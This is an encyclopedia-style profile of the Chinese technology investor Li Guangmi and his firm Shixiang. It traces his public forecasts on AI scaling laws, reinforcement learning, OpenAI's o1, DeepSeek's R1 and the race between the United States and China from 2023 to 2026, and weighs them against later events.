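# Li Guangmi on AGI progress, scaling and the US–China model race

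## Li Guangmi, Shixiang and the ChatGPT period, 2019 to 2023

Li Guangmi (李广密) is a Chinese technology investor who follows artificial intelligence (AI) and comments on it publicly. He runs Shixiang (拾象), a Beijing firm that buys stakes in large private technology companies and publishes much of its research through its own channel, Overseas Unicorns (海外独角兽). Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Li has given much of his attention to the American companies that build large language models, especially OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

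Since January 2024 he has also reviewed the state of the field every few months with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), in a podcast series called the "global large-model quarterly report". He makes forecasts in these conversations, and because the episodes are dated, listeners can compare the forecasts with what happened.

### From Sequoia China to Shixiang

Li joined the technology and media team at Sequoia China, the venture capital firm now named HongShan, after graduating in 2015. He left to found Shixiang in late 2019. Both dates come from F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, an investor profile that software compiled in September 2026, largely from press reports and Shixiang's website. The profile is a usable outline, but its figures are best taken as orders of magnitude. F4 Fund gives a range of $10 million to $250 million for Shixiang's investments, but also states that the firm does not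 publish their size.

Shixiang buys into companies that are already large but still private, not young start-ups as most venture funds do. It buys shares from the companies when they raise money or from earlier shareholders who want to sell. Its clients are Chinese entrepreneurs and internet companies that want to own technology assets around the world. F4 Fund puts Shixiang's assets under management at about $1.5 billion and lists ByteDance, SpaceX, Epic Games and, since 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek among its holdings. Shixiang usually joins rounds that other investors lead. It has between 11 and 50 employees, with offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong and some staff in Silicon Valley.

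This kind of business explains much about the research. An investor who arrives late and pays a high price is betting on which of several established companies will still lead in ten years, not on whether a product will work at all. The firm's slogan, "Research the curve. Bet the decade," expresses much the same idea.

### How the research reaches the public

The oldest form is the company study, a long article on a single firm with its thesis in the title. Shixiang says in show notes collected on the podcast directory Pod Engine (*海外独角兽*) that Overseas Unicorns released nearly 200 research pieces in three years and covered more than 150 companies. By January 2024 it had covered the image generator Midjourney, which had reached ten million users and $100 million in revenue within a year, according to the article's title. It had also covered Runway, which it introduced as the ByteDance of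 video generation. Another article presented the search company Perplexity as more reliable than Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

The firm also invites researchers, founders and other investors to closed-door discussions lasting several hours, then publishes minutes or an edited recording with a note that the views are the guests' own. It also publishes interviews with individual scientists and founders, and a set of predictions around the turn of each year. The set for 2026, titled "AI Best Ideas", contained twenty predictions. In its forecasts at the end of 2025, the firm wrote that "we" might be the last generation of white-collar workers.

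Not all of this is Li's work. In its notes to an April 2026 episode, the firm names a colleague, Penny, as co-founder of Shixiang and initiator of Overseas Unicorns. Penny and three other staff members speak in that episode, and Li does not appear. An article or prediction from the channel is therefore the firm's unless Li signed or said it.

Li himself speaks at length in the quarterly report, which began as a joint production of his firm's podcast and Zhang's. The first joint episode, on 5 January 2024, reviewed the 2023 model race and looked ahead to the coming year. Another, on 24 April, reviewed the first quarter. On 24 June the two discussed why AI applications had not yet taken off, and on 14 September they discussed a change in training methods that coincided with OpenAI's release of o1. The ninth quarterly report appeared in April 2026. These are publication dates, and Li and Zhang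 recorded the September conversation two weeks earlier, before o1 was public. Several later episodes in the firm's feed are all dated 12 June 2025, which looks like the date of a bulk upload and doesn't show when the conversations took place.

Zhang had the larger platform. She had reported for the business magazine *Caijing* and was at Tencent News when the series began. The directory Pod Engine's page for her programme, *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, credits her with thirteen journalism prizes, including awards from the Society of Publishers in Asia every year from 2022 to 2024. Her interviews run from two to seven hours, and the programme had reached 161 episodes by October 2026. Shixiang's podcast had released fourteen in three years.

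### The basic terms

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text or other data by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Later stages turn the result into an assistant or a specialized model. These stages have become more important, but at the end of 2025 the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka still described pretraining as "the required foundation for everything" (Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*).

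Compute means the chips and processing time used to train and run a model. It is the main reason the field interests investors on Li's scale, since it costs very large sums. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists compute as one of the drivers of recent progress, along with better algorithms and better data, and cites the safety report's finding that computing power has grown exponentially since 2012.

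An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A lab can instead keep the parameters private and sell access to the model. Chinese investors mostly call open-weight models "open source", although strictly that term also requires releasing the training code and data.

An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task with many steps, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer.

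Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above. Definitions vary, and finance tends to prefer an economic one. The German index company Solactive (2024), for example, described "highly autonomous systems" that could match and surpass people in economically valuable work. Neither definition has an agreed test, so two people who forecast AGI for the same year may expect different things.

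### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the discussion of March 2023

By the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Overseas Unicorns had published a few articles on the companies behind the new models. One presented OpenAI as a force that would change how people produce things, on the way to a "Moore's law for everything", the title of a 2021 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) An article on Anthropic recounted how its founders had left OpenAI and how Google had sided with them, and its title raised the question of whether AGI was an angel or a devil. Another was billed as covering the AGI prophecies of OpenAI's founder, AI safety and scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, data and compute. The channel's early coverage therefore included the economic case, the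 technical case and, at least in a headline, the worry about danger.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Five days later Overseas Unicorns held a three-hour closed-door discussion, and on 30 March it published an edited recording as the first episode of its podcast, then called *Alignment*. Pod Engine lists about seventeen participants, including Li Guangmi, Li Zhifei, the founder of the speech-technology company Mobvoi, and Fu Yao of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. Around half of the others worked for investment firms, among them Dai Yusen of ZhenFund and Xing Yaopeng of 5Y Capital. The participants had to decide quickly what GPT-4 meant for their own companies and portfolios, but nobody on the list worked at OpenAI or another frontier lab.

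The published outline gives the points of the conversation without naming the speakers, so none of them can be attributed to Li. The group discussed the limits of GPT-4 and considered judging it by whether it surpassed the strongest human at a task, not merely an average one. Someone argued that raising a system from 80 points to 90 is harder than going from 0 to 50, and that OpenAI deserved credit for this slower work as well as for novelty. The comparison that has lasted best is with new graduates. On this view, GPT would allow the "mass production" of an unlimited supply of them. The comparison suits a system with wide knowledge but no experience of the particular workplace, and the participants went on to ask whether ChatGPT could cope with office politics. It also treats the model as labour, whereas most software is a tool that somebody has to operate. The firm's later prediction about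 the last generation of white-collar workers takes this idea much further.

The group also discussed AI-native products, meaning products that could not exist without a model rather than old products with an AI feature added, together with how AI would change software development. This discussion takes up less than five minutes of the edited recording. The next one, on whether OpenAI's general model would leave room for specialised models in particular industries, takes up more than seventeen. That is perhaps not surprising with so many investors present. They wanted to know which companies would be left to sell AI products, even though no one yet knew what those products would look like.

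One participant that day called "AIGC" a typically Chinese story. Much of the Chinese market first discussed the technology under that label, which stands for AI-generated content, and the participant objected that large models would do far more than generate content. The objection was right, and it also applied to the hosts, who had put AIGC in the title of their own article on OpenAI.

The other was that open source might be a false question in the age of large models. As a claim about capability, this has not held up. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The speaker may have meant only that nobody would earn back the cost of training a model and then giving it away, a claim that needs different evidence. Li did not treat the matter as settled,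 and nine months later he discussed the final form of open and closed models with Zhang.

In that conversation, the New Year episode of 5 January 2024, Li and Zhang had moved on from what people were asking in March 2023, which was what GPT-4 could do. They asked who besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still enter the race, what the enormous investments of 2023 had been a bet on, and why the next generation of models would cost more to train even as the price of computing fell. In its notes the firm described a "new Moore's law", under which models would become more intelligent while compute became cheaper, and wrote that this era had only begun. The original Moore's law described a trend that engineers had already measured for some years, while Shixiang's version was a belief about the future in which the firm had a financial stake.

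### Standing among investors, and the AGIX index

It is hard to measure how much weight Chinese investors give to Li's views, and the evidence here doesn't establish that anyone bought or sold because of them. He certainly has access to investors. Partners and analysts from competing funds came to his firm's discussion in 2023, and F4 Fund records that HongShan, his former employer, had him speak at its AI Day in June 2025 on the main line of AGI and his predictions for the year. His clients include founders of Chinese internet companies, who control large budgets of their own.

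The financial interests of Li and his firm are clearer. Shixiang owns shares in the sector it analyses, and in June 2024 it launched AGIX, an index of listed AI companies. The firm screened more than a thousand companies and chose about fifty, grouped into hardware, infrastructure and applications. It advertised the index as the Nasdaq 100 of the AI age.

On 18 July 2024 the New York asset manager KraneShares (2024) listed a fund under the ticker AGIX that tracks the Solactive Etna Artificial General Intelligence Index. Each company in the index has a score for its exposure to AI. KraneShares' *AGIX FAQ* credits the score to Etna Capital Management, the fund's sub-adviser, and mentions neither Li nor Shixiang. The connection to Shixiang is the ticker it printed for its own index, SOLEAGIX, which fits the names Solactive, Etna and AGIX. The ticker does not show who owns Etna or what, if anything,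 Shixiang earns from the fund.

The fund must keep at least 80 percent of its net assets in securities from the index. It also holds shares in private companies directly. It bought into Anthropic in February 2025 and Elon Musk's xAI that July, and the xAI stake became a stake in SpaceX when xAI and SpaceX merged. KraneShares reports that the index gained 30.6 percent from the launch to the end of February 2026, while the Nasdaq-100 gained 27.5 percent. A three-point lead over nineteen months is weak evidence that the score picks the right companies. The whole fund gained 39.1 percent, but part of that gain depends on the manager's own estimates of the private shares' value. Even so, the fund took in $281 million within a month and held $756 million on 1 September 2026, according to Pensions & Investments' *AGIX* fact sheet.

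Shixiang openly describes itself in its show notes as a global investment platform, but it mixes analysis with sales promotion there. In the notes to the episode of 14 September 2024, the firm announced that OpenAI's new model had confirmed what Li and Zhang had guessed two weeks earlier. It also recommended an article on how to take part in the next rise of AI shares. In the closing paragraph, it presented AGIX as a way for investors to capture "AI-alpha", the extra return they might earn from AI.

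## From larger training runs to reinforcement learning, 2024

Li Guangmi began 2024 betting on larger models, but by the end of the summer he was arguing that the labs needed a different way to train them. His view changed over four conversations with Zhang Xiaojun. The show notes on the podcast feed of 海外独角兽 (Overseas Unicorns) list the points made in each, often in just a few words.

### What a larger model costs

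The January conversation was mostly about money. The title of its written version called the spending on large models a hundred-billion-dollar gamble. Li and Zhang expected 2024 to decide which Silicon Valley model companies would lead, and they said OpenAI might have GPT-5 ready within the year.

The gamble depended on scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and measured the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When they divided extra compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data, the loss L fell smoothly as the compute C grew:

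L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. The same ratio applies to every further tenfold increase, so a lab can predict the loss of a large run from several small ones. Each step costs ten times as much as the last and lowers the loss by slightly less. The table starts from a $10 million run, the amount the software company Databricks spent on its model DBRX in early 2024, according to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. DBRX was roughly as good as GPT-3.5.

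| Compute | Cost at constant prices | Loss (start = 100) | Fall from the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $10 million | 100 | |
| 10× | $100 million | 89.1 | 10.9 |
| 100× | $1 billion | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| 1,000× | $10 billion | 70.8 | 8.6 |
| 10,000× | $100 billion | 63.1 | 7.7 |

Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Falling chip prices offset only part of this. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would take almost seven years to fall tenfold, but the labs wanted a new generation of models every year or two. This explains why training bills rose while the price of computing fell, which Li and Zhang had asked about in January.

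An investor cannot use the formula to predict revenue. A model with 11 percent less loss may write much better code or barely better code, and nobody could predict which from the curve.

Shixiang's "new Moore's law" held up well on price. In September the Shixiang (拾象) analysts Cage and hanbo calculated that GPT-4o mini, the small model OpenAI had released in July, cost 1/150 as much to use as the first GPT-4. The original Moore's law would have cut the price by a little over a third in the sixteen months between the two releases. But this was the price of using a model, and the next frontier model still required a larger and more expensive training run.

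### Chips, buildings and power

By April Li was calling AGI a marathon and a great construction project. He and Zhang named compute and building data centres as the main bottleneck, and also discussed energy. They expected the winners to grow larger than the internet-era giants, but asked how much further the scaling law could go and why progress seemed to have slowed.

Others in the industry were thinking on the same scale. A few weeks earlier, Clark had cited a report by the technology publication *The Information* that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate. Even a much smaller installation needs more power than most sites can supply. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2024, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting servers, networking and cooling.

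Li's diagnosis has held up well. *一個被輝達掩蓋的、中美AI最殘酷的物理真相*, an undated article on the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Elon Musk for the view that power and ready data centres were becoming the real constraint in the United States. It also cites an estimate by the bank Macquarie that by 2030 American AI would need extra electricity equal to 50 to 70 percent of the generating capacity the country had added in the previous five years, while the figure for China was 1 to 5 percent. Li and Zhang had already compared the two countries' construction programmes in April 2024.

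The buildout was still growing in 2026, and financing it had also become a concern. A ShanghaiTech University policy note of May 2026 described the industry as asset-heavy and systemically leveraged. It estimated that a group of companies led by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI might offer as much as $135 billion in new shares.

### Waiting for GPT-5

In June Li and Zhang discussed AI applications. They regarded Perplexity, the AI search company, as the only application to have had a breakthrough in the past year, and they thought that neither the models nor the products were good enough yet. They considered which applications might succeed if OpenAI cut its prices to almost nothing, and argued that startups depend on the large companies more than they displace them. The notes also contain a forecast that GPT-5 might appear at the end of 2024 and that new kinds of AI product would multiply about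 half a year later.

Li had thought OpenAI could release GPT-5 in 2024, but it came out on 7 August 2025. On the second part of the forecast, Li and Zhang were right that applications needed better models, but the improvement that started progress in applications came from Anthropic, in a mid-sized update rather than a new generation. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet three days before the June episode appeared. 拾象's analysts wrote in September that the best earlier models could produce about twenty reliable lines of code at a time, while Sonnet could produce a hundred or more, and that this had suddenly made the code editor Cursor much smoother to use.

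The firm's analysts also doubted that large models were a good business. An internet company can serve one more user at almost no cost, whereas a better model attracts harder questions that cost more to answer, and raising the price is difficult. They compared a lab to a shop managing its stock. Using too much compute for training is like stocking goods that nobody buys, and using too much to serve users is like having empty shelves when a rival releases a better model. They added that the product with the most traffic might not create the most value, because the difficulty of the task mattered more.

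### Three ways past pretraining

In the September conversation, Li said that pretraining alone might stall, and he described three ways to keep making progress: multimodal models, which learn from images, sound and video as well as text; clusters of 100,000 chips; and self-play reinforcement learning (RL).

His own firm, 拾象, had doubts about the first route. Its September comparison found that GPT-4o understood images better than other models, but that training on several kinds of data together had produced no visible jump in intelligence. The analysts thought video contained too little useful signal for its volume. Musk's company xAI was already pursuing the second route, bringing a cluster of that size into use in Memphis, Tennessee. This route was also the old method on a larger scale, with the costs in the table above. That left RL, and the show notes present self-play RL as the new scaling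 law.

Ilya Sutskever made the argument about pretraining more famous three months later. He had been OpenAI's chief scientist until May 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company whose only stated aim is to build a safe system more capable than people. Shixiang's analysts described him as the guiding spirit of OpenAI, though they also reported a view that his departure mattered little because OpenAI's direction was already set. In a December talk at the NeurIPS conference, which a Chinese post transcribes under the title *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, Sutskever predicted that "pre-training as we know it will end". He argued that compute keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet to learn from. Li had reached a similar conclusion earlier, although by then many people in the field suspected as much.

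### How a model learns from reward

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human writing by making the next token (a word or part of one) that the writer used more probable. It doesn't reward the model for a better continuation than the writer's.

OpenAI used RL on human ratings to turn its models into ChatGPT. In this method, the model writes whole answers, people compare them, and a second model learns to predict which ones people prefer. The first model then trains to score well with the second. WalkingLabs' *12.3 Self-Play, Self-Evolution, and a Learning Roadmap* explains that the second model is typically less capable than the one it grades, which limits how far the first model can improve.

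A third method replaces the judge with a program that compares the model's final answer with the known solution. Suppose the model attempts a mathematics problem sixteen times, writing out its steps. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. If four attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, and the slightly improved model then attempts the next problem. Nobody has to write out reasoning for the model to copy. But the model must be able to solve the problem at least some of the time, because if all sixteen attempts fail, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

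In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues define self-play by an agent's interactions with copies or past versions of itself. In the training loop that WalkingLabs describes, the current model plays an opponent, learns from the record of the games, and from time to time adds a copy of itself to a pool of past versions so that it doesn't forget how to beat them. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves along with the learner and nobody has to supply new problems.

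Google DeepMind's AlphaGo made this approach famous in Go, where every game produces a winner the program can learn from. Most writing has no such clear result. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI’s Act o1* identifies this as the hard part of copying AlphaGo with a language model, because somebody has to construct the function that scores a response. In 2024 a team from Meta and New York University tried having a model grade its own answers and learn from the grades. OpenAI published an experiment in which a strong model wrote solutions, some of them deliberately wrong but persuasive, while a weaker model learned to catch the errors. Shixiang's analysts saw hints of OpenAI's plans for RL in such work, so the guess about self-play had some basis in published research.

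### The o1 forecast

Zhang released the conversation on 5 September, and OpenAI released o1 on the 12th. Two days later, Shixiang put the episode on its own feed, announcing that language models had formally entered the age of self-play RL.

Li's timing is less impressive than it looks, because Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called "Strawberry", and by late August the rumours were all over the technology press. Shixiang's notes link to one of the firm's own articles, with a title about the Strawberry model's imminent release. Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the Chinese lab Baichuan, had long argued in public for combining language models with RL, according to an interview on the business site 扬帆出海. Li's contribution was to identify RL as the important part of the rumours and explain it to a large Chinese audience before the product came out.

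Li was right about RL itself. According to OpenAI's account, translated by the overseas Chinese site Wenxuecity (2024), RL taught o1 to refine its chain of thought, correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first failed. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent, with one attempt at each. OpenAI also reported that results improved steadily with more RL during training and with more time to think before answering. AITNT's *OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线推演* (2024) called these relationships two new scaling laws for RL.

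OpenAI did not mention self-play. The Wenxuecity article argued that o1's new abilities fitted recent industry talk about self-play RL, but acknowledged that OpenAI had published no detailed technical document. The AITNT article has self-play in its headline, but it also tries to infer the method from outside the company. Shixiang's claim of confirmation was likewise an outside inference.

Better evidence came in January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper on a model that matched o1 in mathematics and code and unsettled the industry. The researchers first applied RL directly to a pretrained model, using simple rules to check the answer and its format. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. People had supplied the problems, and no opponent took part. The team also tried a search method modelled on AlphaGo but gave it up, partly because the function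 that scores unfinished answers was very hard to train, which was the difficulty Sequoia had pointed to.

Li's forecast can be defended if "self-play" loosely means any training in which a model learns from its own attempts. Chinese commentators often used the word this way in 2024, and analysts at Li's firm wrote of a model "exploring" through self-play. R1 fits that definition, but the term then adds nothing to "RL". In the strict sense, the forecast remains unproven for o1, because OpenAI has not published its full training method, and it was wrong for R1, because DeepSeek reached o1's level without self-play.

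R1's method creates a shortage of training problems, and self-play has since become a possible answer. *SPIRAL* points out that RL with checkable rewards depends on problems and answers that people have prepared, and instead trains models on competitive games against improving versions of themselves. In *SPELL*, by Yang, Shen and colleagues, one model sets, solves and checks its own tasks on long documents. Li may therefore have been early about self-play, but in 2024 he presented it as having just arrived.

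Whether RL is a "new scaling law" depends on what the phrase promises. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, notes that its definition in RL is completely different from the one in pretraining. The most careful measurements come from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Performance there followed an S-shaped curve:

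R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. A model that starts at 20 percent, with a ceiling of 60 percent and B equal to 1, reaches 40 percent at C_mid and about 56 percent with ten times that compute. Further compute, however much, adds less than four points in total. A success rate can't pass 100 percent, so some flattening is built into the measure. The curve still supports the part of Li's claim that matters most to a lab, since it can use small runs to predict the results of large ones, but not the idea that one training recipe will keep producing gains indefinitely.

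Spending still shifted toward RL. By June 2025 Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, credited RL with the rapid progress of reasoning models. That November Sutskever repeated talk from Twitter that companies were using more compute for RL than for pretraining, and added that RL yields relatively little learning for the compute it uses, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025). Pretraining remained necessary because RL needs a model that already solves some of the problems. Just after o1 came out, Wang had been more cautious than Li, calling it an upgrade of the existing paradigm and not a change of direction. That description has proved more accurate than the "second half" of AGI that Shixiang announced.

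### OpenAI, Anthropic and Sora

In its September notes, Shixiang suggested a further test of whether RL was going smoothly, based on the performance of o1 and the coming Claude 3.5 models. Its comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, written shortly before o1 came out, had called Claude 3.5 Opus and OpenAI's next model the decisive events of this second half. The test did not take place as planned, because Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic released an improved Sonnet in October and its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025.

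Cage and hanbo, not Li, made this comparison. They believed OpenAI and Anthropic had both chosen self-play RL for their next models but had different priorities. OpenAI's were lower cost and multimodality, while Anthropic's were reasoning and above all code. The analysts were certain that Anthropic would not add video generation to its products. They also thought OpenAI would have trouble keeping secrets from Anthropic, because John Schulman, who had led OpenAI's work on RL, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead its safety research, had both moved there that year.

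They were largely right about Anthropic. Their view of OpenAI was out of date within days, because OpenAI, which they had associated with low prices and voice conversation, released the first major reasoning model. Over the longer term, OpenAI moved towards the priorities they had attributed to Anthropic, as its video model Sora shows most clearly.

OpenAI first demonstrated Sora in February 2024, with clips of up to a minute generated from text. In April, while investors were still excited, Li and Zhang warned that following OpenAI was very dangerous for startups. Analysts at Li's firm expected a public release in the second half of the year, and OpenAI opened Sora to paying users in December. By April 2026, the firm's staff were discussing OpenAI's decision to close Sora and focus on Codex, its coding product. They linked the shift to the enormous sum companies pay in white-collar wages.

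The closure supports the warning, since a startup copying Sora would have faced the same computing bills with far less money. But it does not mean video was a bad business for everyone. The video company Runway, which had been selling tools to film-makers since before Sora existed, raised money in April 2025 at a valuation of more than $3 billion.

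## DeepSeek and the race between the United States and China, 2025 to 2026

Li spent little time on air discussing Chinese companies in 2024. In April he and Zhang spent about seven minutes on how China and the United States differed in building for AGI, according to Pod Engine's outline. In June they spent about five minutes on Chinese AI companies, discussing how the ranking had shifted in half a year and what separated the companies that would survive from those that would fail.

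Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax, the startups most in the news at the time, all survived. In June 2026 investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion, while MiniMax was worth $17.7 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange and Zhipu $95 billion, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). By late October, Zhipu's shares had fallen more than four-fifths from their peak.

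DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that mattered most in 2025, had no outside investors who might lose patience, so the question about survival did not apply to it. Liang Wenfeng founded the lab in Hangzhou in July 2023 and funded it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which uses machine learning to trade.

### The discussion of 26 January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The following Sunday, Li gathered researchers, investors and engineers to discuss it. Shixiang's staff compiled the notes, and Zhang published them at Tencent News the next day. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published an English version, *DeepSeek*, on 28 January, and Cosmia Nebula (2025) soon translated the technical part in *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek*. Shixiang also published its own article, with "several judgments" on DeepSeek in the title. The notes name no speakers and carry a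 disclaimer that they represent nobody's position, so the views below cannot be attributed to Li.

Much of the discussion concerned how DeepSeek had made R1. One participant thought the biggest shock was neither the low cost nor the open release. It was that a model could learn to reason without supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model copies worked examples. That was true of R1-Zero, an experimental version. R1 itself took a longer route:

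1. DeepSeek gave the pretrained model some good examples to start from, then trained it with RL.
2. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 samples of reasoning, to which the team added 200,000 samples of other kinds.
3. The team went back to the original pretrained model and fine-tuned it on all 800,000.
4. A last round of RL adjusted the answers to human preferences.

Other participants pointed to how DeepSeek had saved resources. It did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while American labs, they said, used 16-bit numbers, which take up twice the memory. It had also given up work on images and video to concentrate on language. One participant argued that R1 had not extended what models could do. In this participant's view, it did no better than a model that attempts a problem 32 times and takes the most common answer, and differed only in making the attempts one after another instead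 of in parallel.

The participants also disputed a claim by the chief executive of Scale AI, an American data company, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced chips. They put the number at 10,000 older Nvidia A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, a version Nvidia had made for China before Washington banned it too. They were sure that DeepSeek had bought nothing in breach of the export controls, but cited only public information as evidence. Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) reports market talk from September 2026 that DeepSeek still depended for its main training on Nvidia chips it had obtained by every possible means. This is a reason not to rely on the participants' certainty, although it concerns a later period and doesn't show that any purchase was illegal.

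Participants argued that the controls had left Chinese labs only one path, doing more with less hardware. Someone added that whatever America blocks becomes fiercely competitive once Chinese companies break through, and cited DeepSeek as proof. But DeepSeek trained R1 on American chips, so it is weak evidence for that claim. R1 showed how much good engineers could do with a limited supply of chips, but not whether China could make the ones it was no longer allowed to buy.

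The notes' claims about talent are the easiest to test. DeepSeek's team consisted mostly of young graduates of Chinese universities, and participants thought that hiring one of them away would probably not do much harm. That held for about a year. DeepSeek's V4 report, published in April 2026, marked ten of its nearly 300 listed names as people who had left. The number was small, but Wang Bingxuan, a core author of the first model, had gone to Tencent, and Guo Daya, a leading researcher on R1, had reportedly gone to ByteDance. Huxiu attributes Liang's decision to take outside money, which ended DeepSeek's independence from investors, partly to these departures, because staff held share options with no market price and rivals were offering cash. DeepSeek kept releasing models despite the losses. Another participant had compared the lab to the Whampoa Military Academy, which trained a generation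 of Chinese officers, and correctly expected its people to spread their knowledge through the industry.

### Can a follower lead?

The most quoted idea from the discussion was that progress in AI resembles a staircase, and that a follower can climb each step with a tenth of the pioneer's compute. Participants also said that R1 had corrected the common belief that the two countries were two years apart, and that the gap was three to nine months.

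The ratio reflects the failed attempts that a follower avoids. Suppose a pioneer tries ten ways of teaching a model to reason, at $10 million each, and only one works, for a total of $100 million. A follower who has seen the result knows that the problem can be solved and roughly what the solution looks like, as followers did after OpenAI announced o1, and may need only one or two attempts. A lab that wants to reach the next step first has to pay for its own failures, so catching up cheaply is not evidence that a follower can lead.

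Efficiency might still help, because a lab that spends less on keeping up could put the savings into exploration, and engineers who have learned to economize can run more experiments for the same money. The notes contain reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Methods that save compute on 2,000 chips often fail on 10,000, where keeping the system stable matters more. American labs can also apply DeepSeek's published techniques, with far more hardware. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output, narrows the range of what the student produces and can't make it better than the best teacher.

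R1-Zero is the best counterexample to the view that Chinese labs only follow, because it was the first public demonstration that a large model could develop long chains of reasoning from RL alone. The participants still concluded that China was reproducing other people's solutions. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, another translation of the notes, ends with the same argument that labs would now differ in their ability to come up with the next idea as important as reasoning. Participants also expected explorers to need even more compute, and they did not think R1 would make future frontier training cheaper. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent the day after the meeting because investors assumed the opposite, but the data-center building boom of the next two years supported the participants' view.

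### Open and closed models

R1 also reopened an argument Li's circle had been having since March 2023, when someone at the GPT-4 discussion said open source might be a false question. By April 2024, Musk's xAI and Google had released open-weight models, and Li and Zhang took up the opposite claim, that open models would wipe out the commercial value of closed ones.

The participants in January 2025 held a milder version of this view. They thought customers would use an open model if it could do 95 percent of what a closed one did and the closed one cost too much, so open models would limit what anyone could charge. But developers had not moved to DeepSeek in large numbers, because Anthropic had specially trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use tools and the model followed coding instructions better.

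In April 2026 four of Shixiang's staff, without Li, proposed that cheap models would supply 80 percent of the tokens, while 80 percent of the spending would go to the top 20 percent of models. If those top models supply the remaining fifth of the tokens, a token from them costs sixteen times as much as one from a cheap model. Customers would pay that only if the last few percent of quality were worth a great deal to them.

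Yao Shunyu, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, had explained in January why they might be. In his example, a well-paid engineer has ten tasks a day. A top model gets nine right and a weaker one gets five, but the engineer doesn't know in advance which five are wrong. Finding and fixing the mistakes can easily cost more than the better model. The April 2024 claim treated models as near substitutes, which is much more accurate for a chatbot answering simple questions than for paid work.

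The firm's 80/20 split is a rule of thumb, and inexpensive models are not necessarily open, since American labs also sell small closed models at low prices. DeepSeek's accounts provide some firmer evidence. From January to July 2026 the company took in about 475 million yuan, ten times its revenue for the whole of 2025, and kept a gross margin of 82.9 percent on access to its models. Anyone can download and run those models, yet customers paid DeepSeek well over the cost of serving them. It still lost 715 million yuan in those seven months. A company can thus give a model away and still sell access to it at a profit, but DeepSeek had not yet earned back the cost of developing one, which may be all the speaker in 2023 meant. Huxiu also puts DeepSeek's annualized revenue in September at about $1 billion. That would require monthly sales about eight times the January to July average, so the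 figure needs confirmation.

### The AGI-Next panel

On 10 January 2026 Li moderated a panel at AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing. DeepSeek sent nobody, and the speakers were Yao; Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models; Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist; and Yang Qiang, a computer scientist known for methods of training models on data that stays with its owners.

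Li asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese, and what it would take to go from follower to leader. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Yao called it highly likely. Lin put the chance at 20 percent and considered that optimistic. Tang and Yang gave no number.

Yao's optimism had a limit, since Yao had earlier chosen OpenAI when Li asked which company would lead a new paradigm if one appeared by 2027. The two answers are consistent if "leading" in the optimistic one means doing something best once everybody knows how to do it. Yao's examples, electric cars and manufacturing, fit that meaning.

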